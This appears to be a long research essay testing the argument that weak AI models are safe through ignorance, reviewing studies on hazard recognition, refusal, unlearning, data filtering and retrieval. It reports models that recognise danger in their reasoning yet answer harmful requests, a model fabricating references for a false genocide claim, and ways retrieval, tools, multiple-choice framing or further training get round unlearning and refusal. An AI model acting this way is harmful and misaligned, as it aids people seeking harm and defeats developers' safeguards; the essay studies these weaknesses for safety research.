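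Shanghai AI Lab's results give a rough idea of how large the effect can be. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B scored 77.0 per cent on the WMDP biology questions without step-by-step reasoning and 78.6 per cent with it. On the test of whether proteins are toxic, its score rose from 47.1 to 84.7 per cent. The weights were the same both times, so the model had the knowledge to judge toxicity but mostly failed to use it until it reasoned at length. The other two models the lab tested both ways also improved, by 6 and 14 percentage points.

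The gap also appears on tasks that have nothing to do with harm. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that AI agents in simple text-based grid worlds often had the right information about their surroundings but chose actions that did not reflect it. Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, tested five leading models on nearly 22,000 species. The models classified the species correctly 94.9 per cent of the time but got their conservation status right only 27.2 per cent of the time. Uryu sees this as a gap between knowledge and reasoning. That may be too strong, since a model may never have learned a species' official status, but the results do show that a model can classify a species without knowing how threatened it is.

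If models got better at recognising danger as they gained knowledge, larger models should handle disguised dangers better. Wu and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, using requests in which alarming wording and dangerous consequences varied independently. Google's larger Gemma 3 models answered more of the mildly worded but dangerous requests than its smaller ones did, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models showed no steady trend. This is limited evidence against premise 2, because the study recorded whether models answered, and a larger model may have seen the danger and answered anyway.

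The third way involves models that have no concept of harm. A protein language model learns from protein sequences roughly as a chatbot learns from text. It trains by filling in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and researchers can then use it to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. These predictions speed up medical research, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. The model takes in a sequence and outputs a set of scores, so it cannot warn the user or refuse. A separate program might learn to flag dangerous proteins from the model's internal activity, but the model itself does not judge whether a protein is dangerous.

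Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein language models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). With ordinary training data, the largest model predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins much better than the smallest. Larger models were more useful, but none could recognise hazards, so Premise 2 is false of these models.

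Developers cannot teach such a model to refuse, so they usually try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving out viral proteins made their models worse on those proteins and hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. However, anyone with the missing data and a modest budget could restore the lost ability.

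Software for designing drugs raises the same problem because it can produce toxic molecules as well as medicines (MIT Technology Review, *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, 2026, in Japanese). People may also struggle to recognise the hazard in what these tools produce. The New York Times (2026) quoted a scientist, Dr Hanke, who said there was no consensus on how to judge the danger of a virus designed by an AI model and asked, "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?"

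A defender of the ignorance argument could answer that it was only about chatbots, and that a protein model is no use to someone who cannot interpret its output. The second point is largely true of a protein model on its own, but in that case the protection comes from the user's lack of skill, not from the model's failure to recognise a hazard.

### Seeing the danger and answering anyway

A model can also recognise a hazard and help anyway. From the outside this looks the same as missing the hazard, because the user gets an answer either way. The two are easier to tell apart in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

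Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave several reasoning models 2,000 requests from a public collection of harmful prompts. One program checked whether each final answer was harmful, and a separate language model checked whether the reasoning had identified the risk. In most cases where the answer was harmful, the model had already identified the risk in its reasoning, and for DeepSeek-R1 this was true of 93.7 per cent of harmful answers.

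Mao and colleagues then examined the reasoning that led the models to answer. In more than half of these cases, the model answered on the grounds that adding a warning was enough. A warning helps the cook with the garlic, but it doesn't stop someone from building a bomb. In most of the other cases, the model reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example by supposing that the user might be a student. In a few, the reasoning was muddled.

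These results are consistent with premise 2, since the models had recognised the danger, but they undermine the assumption that a model which recognises a hazard will withhold its help. The harm in these requests was also fairly plain, so the small share of failures to notice is weak evidence of how often the same models would miss a danger like botulism, where nothing in the question points to it.

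Shanghai AI Lab found that Qwen3 32B was better at judging whether proteins were toxic when it reasoned step by step, scoring 86.4 per cent instead of 80.4 per cent. But its refusal rate on openly harmful biology questions fell from 79.1 to 35.7 per cent.

### What a low refusal rate can prove

Shanghai AI Lab's chemistry results at first seem to be strong evidence against premise 2. DeepSeek-V3 answered 77.2 per cent of the WMDP chemistry questions correctly, against 43.3 per cent for two human experts without reference material, but refused only 3.3 per cent of 454 openly harmful chemistry questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scored 64.5 per cent and refused 1.3 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest chemistry score of any model, 53.2 per cent, and refused 92.7 per cent. In biology, the correlation between WMDP scores and refusals of openly harmful questions is about 0.09, which is close to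 zero. The lab suggests that hazardous knowledge and refusal may be independent.

Premise 2, however, is about recognition, and a model with a low refusal rate could have recognised the danger and answered anyway, as DeepSeek-R1 usually did in the experiment by Mao and colleagues. Refusal rates also vary with the questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4.2 per cent of the harmful chemistry questions above and 75.4 per cent of another set of dangerous chemistry requests. The model had the same knowledge of chemistry in both tests, so the difference must come from the questions and how its safety training applied to them.

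*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on the WMDP questions, both as multiple choice and as open questions. Neither model refused more than a handful of the multiple-choice versions, even where it mostly refused the same question in open form. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same whether or not they tended to refuse the open version. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look unaware of hazards even when it would refuse the same questions without the options.

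Amazon tested its Nova Premier model with open questions. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, selected 120 biology prompts to look for signs of uplift. The model refused 17 per cent outright, partly deflected another 18 per cent and answered the remaining 78 prompts directly. Experts had judged that it definitely should not respond to 44 of those 78. They rated its direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nova Premier plainly knew a good deal of biology and often failed to refuse, but the scores don't show whether it had noticed the danger in those 44 prompts.

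It is also uncertain whether these models know enough to help, as the supposed counterexample assumes. Shanghai AI Lab cautions that in earlier studies, models that answered 60 to 75 per cent of WMDP questions correctly gave people no significant uplift over the internet alone. Choosing the right option on a multiple-choice test is much easier than guiding someone through a difficult project.

A clear counterexample to premise 2 would be a model that can demonstrably help with a dangerous task but doesn't raise the danger when someone asks for that help. Among the chatbots, Sonnet in the mirror-life study comes closest, but that evidence is based on a dozen people and one threat. To find out how common such cases are, researchers would need to take one hazard at a time and test whether the same model can supply the help, whether it notices the danger without a hint, and whether it then refuses.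 The Shanghai and Amazon tests measured knowledge and refusal, Mao and colleagues measured recognition and refusal, and Esvelt measured knowledge and recognition.

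## Whether a system can pass on what it does not understand

The searching assistant looked like an exception to premise 1, which ties uplift to knowledge stored in the model's weights. The premise rests on an intuitive principle, which Carter and Nickel phrase in *On Testimony and Transmission* as "I can't give you what I don't have." Philosophers have argued for decades over whether this principle holds for knowledge, and much of that argument applies to machines.

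### The teacher who did not believe her lesson

Philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which one person tells another something. On the transmission view, a listener can come to know a fact from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* attributes part of the view's appeal to a comparison with memory, since nobody can remember what they never knew, and it seems that nobody can learn a fact from someone who doesn't know it. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare trying to learn from such a speaker to relying on a friend to pay your bar bill when the friend is as broke as you are.

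Jennifer Lackey is the view's best-known critic. Lackey (1999), in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission*, separated a strong thesis, that every speaker in a chain must know the fact, from a weaker one, that at least the first speaker must. Her counterexample to the strong thesis involves a schoolteacher. In the later version, which Carter and Nickel quote, Stella is a devout creationist who teaches fourth-grade children. She admits that the scientific evidence is against her and thinks it her duty to teach what the evidence supports. She prepares careful notes from reliable books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe this, so on the usual account she doesn't know it, yet her pupils seem to learn it from her. Lackey explains that people learn from a speaker's words, so the words must be reliable, whatever the speaker thinks of them.

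The main reply is that Stella passes on what other people know. Faulkner (2009), in a review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, argues that the case shows only that philosophers had worded the principle badly. Stella's lesson connects the children to someone earlier in the chain who knows that humans evolved, and one such person is enough. Zimmerman (2008), in another review of the book, thought Lackey's argument succeeded.

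Her allies then looked for chains in which no speaker knows the fact being passed on. Graham invented a Mr Jones, also a creationist teacher, who finds a fossil on a school trip. He correctly works out from evolutionary theory that the creature lived on that spot millions of years ago, and tells the children. No one had known this before, and he doesn't believe it. Carter and Nickel describe a longer chain that starts with three devout physicists. One detects a particle whose existence contradicts their faith, the other two repeat the experiment and approve the paper, and Stella teaches the result, which none of the four believes. The philosopher Tyler Burge answers that in such cases the chain as a whole has the knowledge, much as a research team can produce an explanation that no single member fully understands. Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*,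 still treat it as an open question whether the speaker has to know.

### What carries over to a machine

Stella is a misleading stand-in for a weak AI model because she understands evolution and lacks only the belief, whereas a model that never learned about botulism lacks the facts. Ian, a boy in an earlier example from Carter and Nickel, is a closer match. His father, Rupert, has laryngitis and can't get his laptop online, so eight-year-old Ian rings the internet provider, asks the questions Rupert has written down and repeats the answers. Ian understands none of it, but Rupert fixes the connection. Supporters of the transmission view can set this case aside because Ian works like an answering machine and gives no testimony of his own. They may well be right about testimony, but premise 1 is about help, which Rupert got through Ian.

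Much of the philosophical resistance to talking machines concerns whether their output counts as testimony. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) collects three standard reasons for saying it does not: a conversational AI has no intentions, nobody can hold it responsible for the truth of its output, and people can rely on it but cannot trust it in the full sense. Yet Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", accepts that passengers have a good basis for believing them. Lackey describes a woman whose brain lesions make her mistake deer for horses, but who lies about what she saw and so reliably reports deer when there are deer. Faulkner agrees that people could learn from her by treating her as a thermometer. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers whether the same might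 be true of language models, since a sentence could convey knowledge just because an earlier information state reliably caused it. The objections to AI testimony matter when people have to decide whom to blame for a false answer, but people can still act on a true answer even if it doesn't count as testimony.

The philosophers ask when a listener knows something, but a person who follows a recipe to cause harm only needs it to work. Graham and Bachman retell another of Lackey's cases, in which Pierre, new to Chicago, asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower. By luck, he picks the one reliable speaker in a neighbourhood of liars and incompetents. Lackey holds that Pierre doesn't come to know where the tower is, though he will still get there if he follows the directions.

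A model is unlikely to get a long task right by luck, however. If a method has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole method right only about 12 per cent of the time. The result is of little use to someone who can't tell which steps are wrong. This is a good reason to think that a weak model on its own is not much help with anything difficult.

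Faulkner's requirement does carry over, so a conduit can pass on knowledge only if someone has put it into the chain. For the searching assistant, that person is whoever wrote the web page, so the knowledge behind the help can come from outside the model's weights, contrary to premise 1. An accident doesn't require anyone in the chain to have the knowledge. The garlic recipe's writer, the model and the cook all knew nothing of botulism, but the jar is just as dangerous as it would be if they had known.

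Training on what knowledgeable people wrote connects a model to them more loosely than reading their page does. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It predicts that training will preserve the general features of a body of text more consistently than the source of a particular claim or the reasons for doubting it. If that is right, a model that answers from its weights is like Stella if she had lost her notes and forgotten which books she used, while a model with the right page in its context still has the notes.

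### Removing knowledge and handing it back

Some developers have tried to make models safer through unlearning, a family of techniques for removing particular knowledge from a trained model. They hope, relying on premise 1, that a model without the knowledge can't help with the associated harm. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this isn't enough, because anyone can put the knowledge back by writing it into the model's context.

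One example uses six basic facts about animals: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with an ear, an eye and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept "tiger" to stop the model from reasoning about tigers. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for cats and zebras. A user who writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat can then ask it about tigers as before. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but the model would get worse at reasoning about zebras.

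The argument holds even if unlearning works perfectly. The result would be a model that might as well never have seen the material in training, and one sentence of context gives that model the concept too. The argument therefore applies equally to a weak model that never learned the subject. Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text on biological threats out of their training data and found that the resulting models could still use such information when it appeared in their context.

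The tiger example depends on two conditions that matter for weak models. First, somebody has to supply the definition. A user who can define a tiger already has the knowledge the model lacked, and gains only the model's reasoning about it. A search tool could instead find the definition for both of them. Second, the model needs the basic facts and enough reasoning ability to combine them. A model with no notion of stripes would need an explanation of stripes too, and a weak model will have many such gaps. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models cannot perfectly solve every task from a description alone.

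A defender could try to save premise 1 by defining knowledge more broadly. Shumailov and colleagues themselves define it as any information available to the model, including text in its context and evidence it could retrieve. On that definition, a model that gives real help nearly always has the knowledge, so premise 1 is close to true by definition. But premise 2 would then have to claim that a model recognises the danger in any page it receives, however little it has learned about the subject. The case for premise 2 was that anyone who learns a subject in depth also reads about its hazards, and that gives no reason to expect a model that has read one page to recognise them.

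### From copying to designing

Whether a conduit is enough depends on the help the person needs. The table ranks nine kinds of help roughly by how much the helper must understand about the subject itself, which for the cook is food preservation.

| Kind of help | What the helper must understand | Who or what else could supply the subject knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Nothing | The document |
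| Finding | Which words to search for | The search engine, or a user who knows the terms |
| Translating | Both languages | The document |
| Summarising | The meaning of the text and its main points | The document |
| Organising | Which steps depend on which | Documents that give the order |
| Carrying out | The instructions, and whether each step worked | The document for the steps, tools for the skill |
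| Troubleshooting | Why the method works | A manual for common faults, or an expert on call |
| Adapting | Which parts of the method can safely change | A user who can test the result |
| Designing | The subject | Specialist software or experts, for parts of the work |

Copying a text does not require understanding it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page of a Shakespeare biography that falls out of its binding into a faulty photocopier. The accidental copies still refer to Shakespeare, because they trace back causally to an author who meant him. A photocopied recipe is likewise as useful as the original.

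**Finding** information takes slightly more understanding, since the helper needs the right search terms. A cook or a model that has never met the word "botulism" won't search for it, although the first page either finds may contain it. Choosing between pages that disagree is much harder. Collins and Thorne's *Large language models and scientific discourse* compares how language models gather data with how scientists build knowledge, and draws on a study in which scientists explained why they ignored a fringe paper on gravitational waves. A search engine can find the fringe paper, but knowing to ignore it takes some command of the field.

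A person can translate the garlic recipe without knowing any microbiology, as long as they know the word for "refrigerator". Subject knowledge matters only where the original is vague. If the instruction is "keep cool", a translator who knows about the spores will write "keep in the fridge", and one who doesn't may write "keep in a cool cupboard".

The searching assistant's summary was accurate, since its five steps matched the page. A writer can condense a recipe without knowing what grows in the jar. In an abstract for a conference at UC Irvine (2026), the philosopher Ted Mark treats language models as makers of indirect reports, which state what some authority would say. A user can rely on such a report if, among other things, the authority really is one and the model reports its claim faithfully. The model can do this without knowing whether the claim is true. But ignorance does affect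 what a summariser leaves out. If a safe recipe mentions the fridge only in a closing line about serving, a writer who thinks chilling is a matter of taste may drop it.

Ignorance does more damage in **organising**, which combines material from several sources. Suppose one page acidifies the garlic and keeps the jar on the shelf, while another uses plain raw garlic and keeps it in the fridge. Both are safe, since either acid or cold stops the spores. A system that doesn't know why each page includes its precaution could merge them into plain raw garlic on the shelf. That mistake could cause accidental poisoning, whereas the same sort of error in a difficult and harmful project would more likely ruin the attempt.

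A person can reset a router by following instructions without knowing why they work. A model with tools can do the same, because the document supplies the steps and the tools supply skills such as arithmetic. This works until a step fails.

Troubleshooting starts when a recipe goes wrong. A cook might follow a safe recipe for garlic oil, find that the oil has turned thick and cloudy in the fridge, and ask how to rescue the batch. A helper who knows only that cold thickens olive oil will suggest keeping the jar on the counter, which clears the oil but removes the one thing that was making the garlic safe. To answer well, the helper has to know why the jar was in the fridge. A good manual may cover cloudy oil, and then a conduit can pass the answer on, but no manual covers every fault. Ian could have managed even the other faults, as long as the call centre stayed on the line to hear what had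 gone wrong. A document can't take follow-up questions, so a helper relying on one has to work out the answers it leaves out.

Adapting a method means changing it to suit a different kitchen, a missing ingredient or a larger quantity. Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple machine that replaces each name in a sentence with another chosen at random. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is meaningful but false. A machine that swapped ingredients in the same way would write fluent recipes, and one that replaced the vinegar with water would write a dangerous one. Adapting a method properly takes understanding. No book mentioned Mr Jones's fossil, so he had to apply the theory himself, and he could do so because he understood it, whatever he believed. Some of that understanding can come from the context, as in the tiger example, if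 the model can reason from it. A user who can test each version also needs less from the helper.

In **designing**, the helper produces a method that nobody has written down, so there is nothing to copy or condense. The nearest parallel in the testimony debate is Carter and Nickel's physicists, who announced something new without believing it, but the example works only because they were superb physicists. However, Burge's reply suggests that if the members of a chain can each hold part of the knowledge, a weak model might contribute to a design that it could not produce alone.

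Premise 1 is therefore false for copying, finding, translating and summarising, where the document can supply everything the model lacks. It is more plausible from troubleshooting onwards, and probably close to true for a model designing something difficult by itself. A defender can add that serious attacks depend mostly on these later kinds of help, which is plausible for a beginner. But a trained, threat-aware user may be able to troubleshoot and adapt unaided and need only a translation or a summary. Whether that adds anything to what the internet already offers is a separate question.

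Real models also don't fit neatly at one end of the table. Lederman and Mahowald defend the view that language models are like libraries or printing presses, but then point out that models can invent names for new things, a use of those names that they could not have learned from earlier text. On one theory of mind, this is evidence that models have beliefs and intentions of their own. Whether or not that theory is right, even a weak model is more than a photocopier. It has learned some cookery and some chemistry, and with a good manual in its context it might troubleshoot a batch that it could not have made unaided. Experiments are needed to find out how far down the table a particular model gets when someone gives it the right document.

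## What models do with dangerous information retrieved for them

Several research groups have run experiments of this kind since 2025, mostly on small open models, which anyone can download and run. They put documents into a model's context, or gave it tools to find them, and recorded its answers. Small models that could not answer a harmful question from their training alone often answered it once the right page was in their context. When the page did not contain the answer, the outcome depended on what the model had learned in training.

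### From the request to the answer

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) divides retrieval into four steps: forming a query, fetching documents, placing their text in the context, and answering. Each step requires different knowledge from the model.

The model needs search terms to form a query, and the user has often supplied them already. The cook's question about garlic in oil would work as a query unchanged. Some systems skip this step, since the user may paste in a link or a company may connect its assistant to a fixed set of documents.

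The model may also have to decide whether to search at all, and one that recognises the hazard could decline to do so. Nawal and colleagues gave 11 models 296 harmful requests, with an instruction to consult the web and an optional tool for fetching pages, and counted how often each model tried to use the tool. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, tried for 85 per cent of the requests. The 14-billion-parameter version tried for 34 per cent, and OpenAI's much stronger o4-mini for 1.4 per cent. This roughly fits the idea that weak models miss more hazards, but IBM's Granite 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, tried for only 5.4 per cent, so size doesn't fully explain the differences. A model that doesn't search may have recognised the hazard, or it may have answered from its weights or failed to use the tool. The test measured only attempts, so it doesn't show whether the small models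 would have found anything useful.

A model needs no knowledge of its own to retrieve information, because a search engine or database finds it. In most of the experiments below, the researchers retrieved the information themselves and gave every model the same page, so that no model would look safe merely because its search had failed.

Ordinary software also places the text in the model's context. Many systems shorten the text first, either by summarising it or by keeping only the passages that best match the request. Shortening can remove the answer, and the model that writes the final reply has no influence on whether it does.

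The last step takes skill in reading but, as with summarising, little knowledge of the subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) measured this skill in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, using 1,000 harmless questions from an existing test and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered only 4 to 10 per cent of the questions correctly from their weights, but 82 to 92 per cent when given a passage containing the answer. In a harder version, which mixed in distracting passages and limited how much of the answering text the models received, the scores fell to between 20 and 33 per cent. Small models are therefore good at finding an answer in a passage that contains it, but much worse at picking it out from a mass of other text. A weak model that runs its own searches will usually face conditions closer to the harder version.

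### Harmful questions with the answer on the page

Indira Saravanan and Fraser then repeated the exercise with harmful questions. They listed 20 kinds of harm, from fraud to weapons, and looked for Wikipedia articles that contained usable detail on each. Anthropic's Claude wrote questions that someone with bad intentions might ask and that the articles could help answer. The five models answered 346 of these questions under four conditions: with no documents, with the article that contained the answer, with articles on the same subject that did not contain it, and with articles on unrelated harmless subjects.

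An answer counted as accurate if it gave at least one specific fact or workable method from a reference answer, even if it also included warnings. Claude graded the answers, and two people checked a sample of 100. One agreed with 95 of Claude's grades and the other with 96. The table shows the percentage of accurate answers, with the harmless questions for comparison.

| Model | Harmless questions, page with the answer | Harmful questions, no documents | Harmful, page with the answer | Harmful, related pages without it | Harmful, unrelated pages |
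|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8 | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 84.4 | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 91.9 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Every model answered harmful questions more accurately when given the page with the answer. Qwen's accuracy rose from 15.9 to 82.9 per cent, and Llama's from 6.4 to 41.3 per cent. These results count against premise 1 of the ignorance argument, that a model must have the knowledge in its weights to help. But the conditions were favourable, because Claude had written each question to suit a particular article and the model received only that article.

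Llama read harmless pages slightly better than Qwen did, so it probably scored much lower on harmful pages because it was less willing to answer. Qwen did as well on harmful questions as on harmless ones, which suggests that its safety training had little effect when the answer was on the page. The comparison is rough because the harmful and harmless questions differed in content and were marked differently.

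The researchers measured harmfulness separately from accuracy. Three automatic classifiers assessed each answer, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two flagged it. Every model's share of harmful answers, like its share of accurate ones, was highest when it had the page with the answer. The increase was usually largest for technical subjects such as drugs, explosives and cyberattacks, perhaps because small models can give the fewest details about these subjects on their own. The harmful share was lower than the accurate share, partly because the classifiers did not flag accounts of historical events or answers that gave the details but described them as educational. Agreement among the classifiers was only moderate. Neither measure shows whether an answer would have helped anyone cause harm, and all the answers were already on Wikipedia.

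The models that did better on the harmless questions with the page supplied gave fewer accurate answers to the harmful ones, a correlation of −0.70. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had predicted the opposite, reasoning that a model that reads well should also be better at extracting dangerous facts. They suggest that the larger and more capable models may also have better safeguards. If so, that would support premise 2, that models that know more also recognise more. But with only five models, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about one time in five. The test also recorded only the models' answers, which are weak evidence of recognition.

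### Unwilling and unable

Many safety tests count any refusal as a safe result. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model that is unwilling to answer a harmful question from one that is unable to find the answer. For example, they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 about a violent method. With no documents, the model declined, saying that discussing the subject would be inappropriate and unsafe. With unrelated pages about gardening, it replied that the documents did not mention the subject. Both replies are harmless, but a model that is only unable to answer may well do so when someone supplies a better page. Across the five models, refusals for lack of information generally became more common when the pages were on the right subject but lacked the answer, and more common still when the pages were unrelated.

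Safety tests are usually run on a model without search or other tools. If a weak model gives harmless answers, its developer may therefore credit its safety training when the model simply doesn't know enough to give dangerous ones. The developer may then connect it to a search engine, which can supply the missing information.

Lack of knowledge only partly explains the low scores with unrelated pages. Gemma answered 25.7 per cent of the harmful questions accurately with no documents, but only 2.0 per cent when given articles on subjects such as birds and gardens. Whenever there were documents, the instructions told the model to use nothing else, and it seems to have complied. The two right-hand columns of the table therefore understate what the models could have contributed from their weights if the instructions had allowed it.

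A model may also give a harmless answer because it lacks the competence to give a harmful one. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a follow-up on retrieval across languages, counted the decision to fetch a page separately from the answer. It also audited the harmless answers that four small models gave in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0 per cent were genuine refusals, while in 51.5 per cent the model either claimed difficulty with the language or gave nothing usable.

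### Models that never learned the subject

An ordinary model may have learned more in training than its answers show, so it is hard to tell whether a retrieved page supplied a fact or only prompted the model to recall it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own 6.9-billion-parameter models on text they controlled. They trained one model on an unfiltered collection and others on versions without the documents that resembled writing on biological threats. The strictest filter removed any document that contained several terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training.

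The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general subjects but far worse on questions about biological threats. When they had to rate each possible answer separately, without comparing the options, they scored at about the level of chance. Further training largely failed to teach them the subject, even with up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related scientific text.

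O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models closed-book, from stored knowledge alone, and open-book, with the relevant passage supplied. They had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial for one with it. The filtered models lacked the knowledge closed-book but, like the unfiltered model, performed well open-book. Even 300 million tokens of further training had left the filtered models largely ignorant, but one abstract was enough for them to answer the question it covered.

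This is the clearest evidence that a model can use dangerous information it has never learned, but the use is modest. A layperson could pass the test with the abstract in hand, so it measures reading. The models had not been trained as chatbots or taught to refuse, so the experiment didn't test whether they would recognise a hazard or turn a request down. Nor did anyone judge an answer to be harmful. A high score meant only that the model had picked the right options on subjects that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. On the public test that supplied the subject matter, always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing. When the researchers measured stored knowledge, they therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also remark that a model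 with a search tool probably gives limited uplift over the tool itself.

Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the supplied passage. It is further training on examples of dangerous and ordinary text, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the dangerous examples and leaves its activity on ordinary text unchanged. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking tended to get the biology questions wrong even when the passage contained the answer. Filtering keeps a subject out of the weights, while circuit breaking makes the model handle the subject badly wherever it comes from, including a web page. Together they resisted more of the attempts to get round them than either did alone.

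Further training undid circuit breaking fairly quickly when the researchers used it without filtering, even when the training text had nothing to do with biology. No combination of the techniques held up against further training on the subject followed by an open-book test. This weakness matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. Filtering alone does not prevent open-book answers, which O'Brien and colleagues see as an advantage for a model that a company runs on its own computers. The company could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and let trusted users, such as biologists, connect the model to a database that contains it.

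### Looking up what a model has forgotten

Two studies from 2026 gave models tools to look for information themselves, which is closer to how people use assistants. Both tested models after unlearning, and neither used dangerous subjects.

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, on facts about famous people. The score measures how much of the wording of a reference answer appears in the model's reply. The original model scored 57.7 without tools. Unlearning lowered the score to 44.6, but giving the unlearned model tools such as web search raised it to 68.6, above the original. On a test of facts from the *Harry Potter* books, the scores were 37.9 before unlearning, 9.7 after it and 29.8 with tools, so the tools recovered about 70 per cent of what unlearning had removed. Three other unlearning methods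 gave similar results on the test about famous people.

After unlearning, the models also tended to call on their tools more often for forgotten subjects, which suggests that they searched for what they could no longer recall from their weights. Chen and colleagues tried to counter this with a second round of training that penalised a model for looking up the forgotten subject. This lowered the score on famous people from 68.6 to 47.5, and the model could still use its tools for other purposes.

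Two things make it hard to predict from these results what a weak model would do with dangerous subjects. First, facts about celebrities and *Harry Potter* are among the easiest things to find on the web, whereas instructions for a difficult and dangerous task may be scattered, incomplete or wrong. Second, the unlearned model's score of 44.6 shows that it still knew a good deal about the people in question, and the questions themselves indicated what it had to search for. A model that had never encountered a subject might choose worse search terms and be less able to tell a good page from a bad one.

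Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, used 200 invented authors so that the models could not already know about them from the web. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on facts about these authors, then applied three unlearning methods to each to make it forget 5 per cent of the facts. A memory store that automatically added relevant notes to the context raised scores on the forgotten facts for five of the six resulting models. A search tool lowered the scores of all six, with the average falling from 29.7 to 12.9 on forgotten facts and from 34.9 to 17.3 on facts the models were supposed to keep.

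The fall in performance on retained facts shows that the search tool made the models worse at answering, not better at forgetting. In most cases, one of the two models returned nothing for between a quarter and a half of the questions. The other searched and answered, but poorly. Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text may have clashed with what unlearning had done to the weights. The benchmark is weak evidence either way, because they contradict themselves about its contents, saying that it covers all 200 authors and also that it holds no record of the forgotten ones. Still, it is a reminder that a small model can be bad at using tools, which supports the ignorance argument. The memory store worked without any decision from the model, whereas the search tool required the model to decide when to search and what to do with the results.

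### When the page does not contain the answer

In the experiments with supplied pages, those pages contained the dangerous detail. Nawal and colleagues also tested pages that argued against the request. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects and rated each page from 1 to 5. A page rated 1 opposed the request, for example by warning of the risks, and a page rated 5 provided exactly what the request asked for. Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered the requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

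The models averaged 1.80 with no page, 2.91 with the most helpful pages, and 2.25 with pages that opposed the request. Seven of the eight were more compliant with opposing pages than with no page. With pages on unrelated subjects the average was 1.72, so the effect depended on the subject of the page and not just on extra text. Six stronger models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted in the same direction, but three of them by less than a tenth of a point.

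How the page reached the model also made some difference to the score. Across all the pages, it averaged 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request, 2.47 when the researchers pasted the text in, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page before receiving the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues think a model that has already begun to act on a request is less likely to refuse it. In a smaller set of models, replacing each page with a 400-word summary removed about a third of the increase in score compared with having no page. Keeping only the most relevant passages removed almost none of it, and filters reduced the harm without eliminating it.

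If a page contains only warnings, any harmful content in the answer has to come from somewhere else. The researchers tested two Qwen models on 100 requests each and examined the cases where an opposing page had raised the score, 26 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 28 for the 14-billion-parameter one. When GPT-4o scored the pages themselves as if they were answers, they averaged about 2, while the models' answers averaged more than 4. About 90 per cent of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page.

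In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to work a false claim of genocide into an encyclopedia article. It refused when it had no retrieved page. When given a fact-check that debunked the claim, it wrote the false passage and added reference numbers that were not on the page.

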